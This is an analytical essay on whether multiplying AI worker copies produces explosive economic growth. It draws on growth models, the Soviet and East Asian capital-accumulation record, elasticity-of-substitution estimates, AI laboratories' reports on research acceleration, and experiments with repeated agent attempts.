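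On another point, the discussants make Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach. For growth to continue endlessly, AI has to do only a set of tasks that is sufficient for output to keep growing, not all work. Professional athletes, for example, can stay human without limiting growth.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes instead that AI can never do some essential physical tasks, because of an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He noticed that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for computers than mathematics. If thinking and physical work each have a weight of one-half in a Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling compute raises output by 41%, and workers keep half of all income. Growth continues only because Cobb–Douglas implies a σ of 1. With a lower σ, the same physical tasks would again put a ceiling on output.

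Bara also works through an example in which physical tasks can be automated but need ten million times as much compute as mental ones. If compute grows 22% a year, AI can take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the wait for physical work would be about 19 years, so even an enormous gap in compute requirements can be overcome quickly if compute keeps growing exponentially. However, automating physical work also requires robot bodies, which more chips do not provide.

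### GATE, from chips to growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes the production of compute, which Restrepo took as given. In the model, spending on chips and on research into better chips and software determines the supply of effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as more hardware.

Part of that compute trains models. Once training runs pass a threshold, each further tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do a fixed additional fraction of all tasks, until it can do all of them. The rest runs digital workers. The number of workers on each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker needs.

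In *GATE* (2025), human and digital workers can replace each other within an automated task. A CES formula combines the tasks into total labor, with a default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6. Total labor combines with physical capital and natural resources to produce output. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and new investment to make people as well off as possible over time, and the cycle repeats.

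*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, in its default run, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the paper's looser definition of explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. The paper then adds three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who lose their tasks cannot switch to others. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

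The formula for crowding shows roughly how growth can be so fast while people still do most of the work. Suppose machines do 30% of tasks without limit and everyone moves into the other 70%. At a σ of 0.6, effective labor then rises about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year if this happens over five years. At the pace of Jones and Tonetti's slower run, machines would need about 21 years to take over the same 30%. GATE's high growth rates therefore come more from very fast automation than from weak bottlenecks.

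Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's default numbers, and call growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. They are puzzled that the model puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but allow that investors may see problems the model leaves out. Since investors are already eager to fund AI, I suspect that a gap this large comes from a flaw in the model.

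One likely problem, according to Epoch AI, is that software in the model can replace all human labor without any robots. Another is that physical capital enters the production formula in Cobb–Douglas form, so a shortage of factories slows growth but never sets a hard limit.

One outside reviewer for Epoch AI also objected that the model holds σ constant, although the relationship between people and AI is likely to change, which could alter its predictions. For example, AI that handles routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but later AI may supervise or replace them. The reviewer also wanted more attention to new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. Another outside reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought the model was far too conservative and in effect ignored AI workers that are faster or better than any person. Greenblatt doubted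 that it captured how much these workers might speed up the construction of chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than what Greenblatt considered most likely.

### Feedback that outruns diminishing returns

Greenblatt's objection rests on the idea that bottlenecks are just more problems for AI workers to solve. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage expressing this idea. According to the passage, robotics may take longer, but once models can automate AI research, progress will be rapid, with "the automated AI engineers themselves solving all the remaining bottlenecks".

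*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a model with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic feedback loop. But ideas get harder to find, which slows growth. Growth explodes if the combined effect of the loops is stronger than this slowdown, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

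Some made-up numbers show why the combination matters. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency leads to another 0.8 of a doubling. Progress then levels off at five doublings in total, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. If better chips and higher output add another 0.3, each doubling leads to 1.1 more, and progress accelerates.

A low σ weakens these loops because the tasks AI already does well become less important as they get cheaper. AI makes up for the loss by taking over new tasks, so Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti's model works in much the same way, so the two teams disagree more about speed than mechanism.

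| Model | Automation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Infinite shortly before 2060 |
| *GATE*, default | 30% of tasks | Above 20% a year |
| *GATE*, added obstacles | 40% of tasks | 12% a year |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Infinite within six years |

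With only 5% automation elsewhere, the six-year result depends mostly on software research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually judge the strength of the feedback loop in that research by comparing past improvements in algorithms with the growth of research inputs. Data from AI companies would be needed to determine whether a shortage of compute for experiments would break the loop.

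Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. The estimate is 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration therefore depend on laboratories and factories, which take time to build.

### How fast machines can build machines

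Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not be enough. If robots, chips and power stations can produce more robots, chips and power stations without human labor, growth depends on how much output goes back into them:

*growth rate = share of output reinvested ÷ years of output needed to replace all capital − yearly wear*

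In Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy, 20% of output is reinvested, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and it depreciates by 5% a year. A fully automated economy with the same figures would grow by only 3% a year. Reinvesting half of output would raise growth to 15%, and halving the cost of the machines as well would raise it to 35%. Robots that make robots would therefore produce explosive growth only if they were also cheap for what they produce and kept getting cheaper, or if the country gave up a great deal of consumption to build them.

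Expanding capital faster also costs more. In GATE, adding an amount *i* to a capital stock *K* costs *i + a·i²/(2K)*, where *a* is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious strain. If *a* is two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year adds 10% to the cost of the machines, and expanding it by 50% adds 50%. The formula has no minimum construction time, so a planner willing to pay can expand as fast as it likes. Real power stations and chip factories do have a minimum construction time with current methods. AI workers might shorten it, but at first they would have to work with the construction crews, equipment and permits that already exist.

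The two camps' most important disagreement is about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's runs both use a σ of 0.3, yet one gives 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other an explosion before 2060. The choice of σ matters less at a given speed. If machines automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the crowding formula gives growth of 2.4% at a σ of 0.3 and 4.3% at 0.6.

If the optimists are right, reaching rapid growth first could also give a country a lasting advantage over its rival. If one country grows at 20% a year for two years while its rival grows at 2%, its economy gains about 38% relative to the rival's, and it keeps that gain if both then grow at the same rate. More AI copies would help mainly by starting the rapid growth sooner, which they can do only if the number of copies, rather than construction or experiments, is limiting automation.

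## Economic history: growth by adding inputs

Growth models can only project what happens when one input grows much faster than the others, but the Soviet Union provides a historical example. It expanded its machines and factories this way for half a century.

Economists call growth extensive when it comes from adding inputs and intensive when it comes from getting more output from the same inputs. To separate the two, they subtract the growth of labor, capital and land, each weighted by its importance in production, from the growth of output. The remainder is productivity growth. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994) gives the example of a man who digs a ditch faster with a bulldozer than with a shovel because he has more capital, not because he is more efficient.

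### The Soviet slowdown

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and a large rural population with too little to do. Its planners raised investment from 8% of output in that year to over 20% by the mid-1930s, and to 35% by 1989. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, gives these growth rates, in percent a year:

| Period | Output | Labor | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
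| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Soviet output growth fell by more than half after 1970, although capital kept growing by over 6% a year. Estimates that assume a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1, show that productivity stopped improving around 1970. Most specialists blamed central planning for giving managers little reason to innovate, but managers had faced the same incentives for decades, so those incentives don't easily explain why productivity would have stalled then.

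In 1970 Martin Weitzman estimated σ from Soviet data instead of assuming it, and got 0.40. A σ that low can explain the slowdown without a fall in productivity growth, because extra capital adds little output once there are too few workers to use it. If Weitzman's estimates describe the economy of 1950, adding 1% to the capital stock that year would have raised output by 0.64%. By 1970 capital per worker had quadrupled, and adding 1% would have raised output by only 0.19%. By 1985 capital per worker had more than doubled again, and the gain would have been 0.06%. With a σ of 1, the gain would have stayed at 0.64% throughout.

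Evidence from Soviet factories fits this explanation. The share of first-shift jobs that were unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985, and a research director at the state planning agency reported in the 1970s that 10% to 12% of new capital stood idle for lack of workers. When Allen put Weitzman's estimates and the actual investment rates into a simple growth model, the simulation reproduced the fast growth and the slowdown, and its figure for income per head in 1989 was within 10% of the actual one.

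### Whether σ was really so low

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) repeated the exercise with data up to 1987 and found a σ of 0.37 and roughly constant productivity growth. Easterly and Fischer also noted that Japan and South Korea had relied on added capital about as heavily as the Soviet Union. Japanese investment rose from 17% of output in 1950 to 38% in 1989, yet income per head rose more than ninefold, compared with two and a half times in the Soviet Union. They attributed the difference to σ, which was around 1 or higher in estimates for Japan.

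*The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found an error in this work. The equation let the level of productivity jump at the start of each decade, when it should have let the growth rate change. Correcting the equation gives a σ of 0.75, according to *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017). The margin of error is much larger, and productivity growth falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but again found a low σ with a modified model. Saul estimated σ at 0.69 using newer figures for output and labor. Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* summarizes Beare as concluding that the data provide almost no information about σ.

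That uncertainty greatly affects the estimated value of additional AI copies. In the earlier example of a tenfold increase, the marginal value of a copy falls about tenfold if σ is 0.75 and about 270-fold if σ is 0.37.

Allen accepts that extra Soviet capital produced little, but calls the low σ an illusion. He argues that planners wasted the money by modernizing old steel mills instead of building new ones, as Japan did, and by spending heavily on Siberian oil and minerals as older deposits ran out. Between 1975 and 1985, the capital stock in iron and steel grew by 55%, while output grew by 10% and employment by 9%. A labor shortage alone should have affected all industries similarly, but electricity generation increased output by 50% with 70% more capital. Fitting a production function to wasted investment will give a low σ however easily the technology lets capital replace labor. Similarly,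 a company that gets little from additional AI workers may lack complements, or it may have assigned them work of little value, which is easier to fix.

### The argument over East Asia

From the mid-1960s to about 1990, income per head in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by 6% to 7% a year. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) subtracted the contribution of inputs such as employment, education and investment, and found that productivity in all four economies had grown at rates that were ordinary for rich and Latin American countries. Many economists had assumed that it rose exceptionally fast. In Singapore, the employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51%, and the share of workers with a secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. Investment there rose from 11% of output in 1960 to 47% in 1984.

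Krugman used these findings to compare Singapore with Stalin's Soviet Union. Both had grown by mobilizing people and capital, and a country can do that only once. Singapore had already put half its population to work and could not double that share again, so its growth had to slow. Krugman made an exception for Japan, whose efficiency had also risen quickly.

The most interesting reply uses prices. If Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, each additional machine should have earned less than the one before. Chang-Tai Hsieh found that the return to capital had stayed constant, according to the 2002 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revised TFP growth for Singapore looks much better* (2012). His price-based estimates of productivity growth were over 2 percentage points a year higher than standard estimates in Singapore and 1 point higher in Taiwan, but about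 the same in South Korea and Hong Kong. But Fernald and Neiman show in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation or Doing Less with More in Singapore* that subsidies and monopoly power can make the two measures differ, and that both can differ from true technical progress.

Hsieh's method is still useful for AI because current spending on AI offers a similar check on whether the value of extra work is falling. The East Asian record also shows that extensive growth can be well worth having. Singapore's growth slowed, but it is now one of the world's richest countries.

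### Estimates for market economies

Economists have estimated σ between capital and labor many times. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues reviewed these studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* and attributed the large estimates to choices of method and to publication bias, in which some results are published more easily than others. Jones and Tonetti cite the review's corrected average as 0.3. They also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 in a 2025 paper by Young.

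These figures are a problem for the usual account of the Soviet slowdown. If σ is between 0.3 and 0.7 in market economies, a Soviet value of 0.4 is not unusual and cannot explain why extra capital stopped being useful there but not in Japan. Japanese capital may have stayed useful because it was invested better, as Allen argues, or because companies kept finding new tasks for their machines.

When wages rise, companies use machines more in tasks that are already automated and also automate tasks that people used to do. Estimates of σ between capital and labor include both responses. Substitution would be harder if the division of tasks were fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks and use 0.3.

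Probably none of these numbers applies to AI workers. An AI worker is capital that does the work of labor, so it doesn't fit clearly into either category. Its complements include permits, experiments and management decisions, which the data don't record as separate inputs. The estimates also average over whole industries or economies, but a software company can probably substitute AI for other inputs far more easily than a company running drug trials. Estimates from inside AI companies, which compare researchers with computing power, are more relevant but cover only one kind of work.

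### Computers and the supply of new tasks

Computers are the nearest precedent for an input that became thousands of times more plentiful. As the discussion of production models noted, their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which fits a σ below 1. Assuming that businesses' computing power grew a thousandfold relative to their output over that period, this fall would imply a σ of about 0.95 if computers had kept the same tasks throughout. Under the same assumptions, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced the share to about one ten-millionth of its starting level.

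So either σ is close to 1 for computers, or businesses found new uses for computing power almost as fast as the old uses lost their value. The second explanation fits Jones and Tonetti's estimate that productivity growth since 1950 would have been at least 87% lower if machines had taken on no new tasks. Without those new tasks, machines and other capital would have earned almost none of private business income by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and improving them further would have added almost nothing. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1987, the car industry's productivity growth up to 2017 would have been at least 57% lower. The figure is 50% for retail and software and 20% for computer manufacturing.

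The 87% figure depends on ChatGPT's judgment of when machines took over each task, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Their calculation divides the resulting automation rate by 1 − σ, so an error in either number can badly distort the result. The loss is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. A σ of 0.5 also requires people's own productivity and all other sources of progress to have declined by a combined 0.9% a year since 1950, which is hard to believe.

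Halving ChatGPT's automation rate has an even larger effect. The paper gives no figure for the resulting loss, but the guaranteed loss would shrink to a few percent because the machines' advantage over people nearly disappears. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used a σ of 0.5, and the same change cut the loss from 134% to 45%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. New tasks for machines were probably important, as the history of computers also suggests, but the accounting cannot measure their importance.

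### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like Soviet capital, AI workers are multiplying much faster than anything they work with. Soviet capital per worker took 35 years to grow about ninefold. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the past year, and at that pace it would grow ninefold in about a year and a half. No country can expand its laboratories, power grid or skilled workforce nearly as fast.

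The Soviet case also supports the earlier point that extra copies are worth most to a country that has few of them and plenty of complements. In 1928 the Soviet Union had millions of people who could become more productive as soon as they had machines, so capital was very valuable. By the 1970s the country had run short of workers to operate the machines.

But AI workers also get cheaper and better. Soviet planners had to devote a growing share of output to investment, whereas falling prices let a country run more copies for the same money. A lower price does not make an additional copy more useful, but a better model can, because it can take on tasks that earlier ones could not. New tasks also kept computers valuable. This weakens the case for a lasting advantage from numbers alone. If two countries have similar models, the one with more chips has more workers for the same set of tasks,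 and that kind of advantage runs into diminishing returns soonest.

Unlike Soviet machine tools, AI workers may also produce new ideas. If they discover better materials or production methods, other inputs become more productive, and extensive growth in the number of copies leads to intensive growth in the economy. Past growth in the human research workforce gives some reason for caution. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak.

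Economists disagree about why growth has slowed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues think that ideas are getting harder to find. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If they are right, more AI researchers would help, although each would achieve less than researchers did in the past. Using more than four decades of company data, Teresa Fort and colleagues found that companies get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that companies with more ideas still grow faster. Yet growth has slowed across all companies, whatever their research output. EIG suggests possible causes including an aging population, political favors for large incumbents and the slow spread of ideas from leading companies to the rest. More AI researchers would do little about the first two, and would help with the third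 only if other companies adopted their discoveries.

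## Estimates from AI laboratories: researchers, code and experiments

AI companies use AI workers heavily in their own research, so shortages of complements should appear there early. Their research has three main inputs. Human researchers decide what to try and judge the results. AI workers, often called coding agents, write code, start training runs and watch them for problems. Experiments need the same chips that run the AI workers.

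*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of released models. It also quotes OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. A company that divides its chips sensibly shifts them from experiments to AI workers until an extra chip would be worth the same in either use. The increase therefore suggests that AI workers had become much more valuable to OpenAI.

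Compute for experiments also seems to be scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allotted to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. By those figures, the total allotment fell by only about 2%, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

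### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers and research compute can replace each other. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and for each 1% fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.58% more of it per employee. The strength of this response, σ, is therefore 2.58. At that value, if labor and compute start out equally important, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would provide 4.6 times as much research effort.

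Whitfill and Wu then used the number of experiments instead of computing power, because a realistic test of a new idea takes more chips as models grow. They estimated how many experiments each company could run at close to full scale by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. The σ between these experiments and researchers was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

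The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. This strong response gives a σ of about 2.6. Now suppose the company's models also take six times as much compute to train. A full-scale experiment then costs three times as much as before, relative to wages, but the company runs the same number per researcher. It has not replaced any of the expensive experiments with researchers' time, so σ is zero.

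The choice therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If AI workers get better at using small runs to predict the results of large ones, each chip provides more useful experiments and the bottleneck eases. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, gives some reason for doubt. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the early phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so the benefits of many improvements may appear only at large scale. But companies may have found such improvements because they were training ever larger models, and with a fixed supply of chips they might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

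The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The lower value would make researchers and compute complements.

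The data also end before capable agents arrived, and the calculation assumes that people did all the research. Repeating it for AI workers would be difficult because cheaper chips make both AI workers and experiments cheaper, so the relative price that Whitfill and Wu relied on would hardly change.

A country with more chips benefits from this shared dependence. Suppose researchers, AI workers and experiments each account for a third of research costs and σ is 0.5. Multiplying only the number of AI workers by ten would raise research effort 1.43-fold, but multiplying both AI workers and experiments by ten would raise it 2.5-fold. Heim's argument therefore applies better to AI research than to drug discovery, where more chips do not provide more laboratories. The advantage shrinks if the country uses its extra chips to train larger models, because each full-scale experiment then needs more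 chips too.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did not try to determine how labor and compute combine. They asked how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next. Better algorithms (A) produce more capable models (C) from the same training compute. More capable models add to research effort (R), which leads to still better algorithms. Progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips if:

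*(g_A ÷ g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1*

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, so their ratio measures how much efficiency rises for a given increase in effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. ε_CA is the number of points a model gains on this index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, and they put it at 6.5. ε_RC is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point.

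With these values, ε_RC must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gain takes less than a month.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

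In the terms used earlier for feedback loops, a gain of 9% per point means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, so progress fades unless companies keep adding staff and chips. Changing one assumption at a time moves that figure a long way:

| Assumption | Further doublings from each doubling |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
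| Research effort grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 0.27 |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the latest 8 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

The first two changes are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Research effort is also now growing faster than threefold because internal AI use is growing rapidly.

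It is also plausible that most of the gains are recent. In early 2025, a well-known study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, so most of the benefit must have come later. An average of 9% is therefore compatible with a current value above 15%. Tenfold progress in algorithms is harder to believe. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement, it would add 15 points a year to the index, which is more than the index actually gains from better algorithms and more training compute together.

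The paper also estimates the value of extra AI workers from AI workers' share of research spending, as Benjamin Jones's model does for machines. Doubling the number of AI workers adds about 7% to research effort when that share is 10%, and about 23% when it is 30%. No laboratory has published this share.

More capable models help for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. By that estimate, AI workers would have to account for between half and all of research spending for a one-point gain to raise research effort by 15%.

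METR also compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but they show how quickly the value of more AI work can fall when the easy improvements run out.

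Even a strong feedback loop may not last if AI improves only some of the steps in training, because the other steps then limit progress.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI workers are much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measured how often its coding agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

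| Task | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that serves models | | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautions that the increases may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, not only better models. People also still have to notice when agents fail. A comparison with OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) implies that the company's agents succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that agents did very little high-level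 planning.

The amount of AI work has nevertheless grown a lot. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), reads OpenAI's November charts as showing a 900% increase in the use of agents since July and about eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly leveled off. A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove a shortage, because researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments, and the number per researcher had reached a record in August.

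Anthropic reports even faster growth in code. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither number measures how much faster the research is going.

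### How much faster research is going

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic made a similar estimate, just below two, in the private version of its August risk report.

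Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The available evidence is inconclusive. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI workers. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, around when models that reason step by step emerged and well before AI workers could do much research.

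Still, if 80% of a doubling is due to AI, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic only about 1.8-fold, while code per engineer has grown 45-fold. Amdahl's law is one possible explanation for the gap. Suppose writing code used to take 45% of the time in a research project and is now 45 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project would then go 1.79 times faster, and even instant coding would raise this only to 1.82. Further growth in code would add almost nothing, and AI workers could add much more only by taking over other parts of the research.

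The real share of coding is unknown, and the code has probably changed. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers add tools and tests they would have skipped before, so the average line is less valuable. METR (2026) says code output is difficult to translate into research productivity, although METR has also argued that an earlier eightfold rise in code at Anthropic plausibly meant that researchers had become more than twice as productive. Researchers' productivity can rise faster than research progress if the rest of the work has to wait for experiments.

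Answers from OpenAI's researchers suggest a smaller gain there. In the November report, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents. Suppose that cutting a team's staff, agents and compute by 30% would reduce its output by at most 30%. Cutting only the compute should then reduce output by no more than that, so a researcher who would give up no more than 30% of the compute to keep the agents values them at no more than a 1.43-fold increase in output. By the same reasoning, the limit based on the staff answer is 1.67-fold. The questions were hypothetical, but both limits are far below the eightfold rise in code. The researchers also seem to value 1% of their compute more than 1% of their colleagues, which would make sense if compute were the scarcer input.

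Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a more optimistic reading of METR's findings, summarizing them as showing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. But progress can speed up even while each extra AI copy adds less than the last, as long as the number and quality of copies rise quickly enough.

### Measuring the value of another copy

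Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to find out what limits AI research. Laboratories could publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI workers. They could also ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The most reliable test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, which would be cheaper with AI workers than with people.

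Doubling one input would reveal little about σ, however. If labor and compute are equally important, doubling labor alone yields 1.33 times the research effort at a σ of 0.5 and 1.47 times at 2.58, a difference managers could hardly detect. Ten times as much labor yields 1.8 times the effort at the lower σ and 4.6 times at the higher.

A laboratory can give a team ten times as many AI workers, which it could not easily do with people. It could therefore test how much the additional workers help by varying their number at random while keeping each team's researchers and compute for experiments fixed. The test would measure how much less compute the team then needs to train an equally capable model. Counting lines of code would not measure this saving, and a capabilities index would also reflect any increase in training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic could run such a test now, but neither has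 published one.

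## Controlled experiments: adding more agents to the same task

Several research groups have run simpler tests of what additional AI workers contribute. They give the same task to one copy of a model, then to ten or a hundred copies, and compare the results. Most of these studies call the copies agents.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more copies is to let each one try the problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so:

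*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. When s is 10%, the second attempt adds 9 percentage points and the twentieth adds 1.4. When s is 0.1%, the hundredth attempt adds about 90% as much as the first, and ten times as many copies have almost ten times the chance of success. A large AI workforce therefore has its greatest advantage on problems that a single copy almost never solves.

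Returns diminish faster when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is still 10%, but ten attempts at each problem solve only 45% of the set, and no number of attempts solves more than half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed 256 attempts by a small, older model at each of 500 mathematics problems. Single attempts succeeded 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, 20 attempts at each would have solved 99.8% of them, but the model solved only 88% even with 256.

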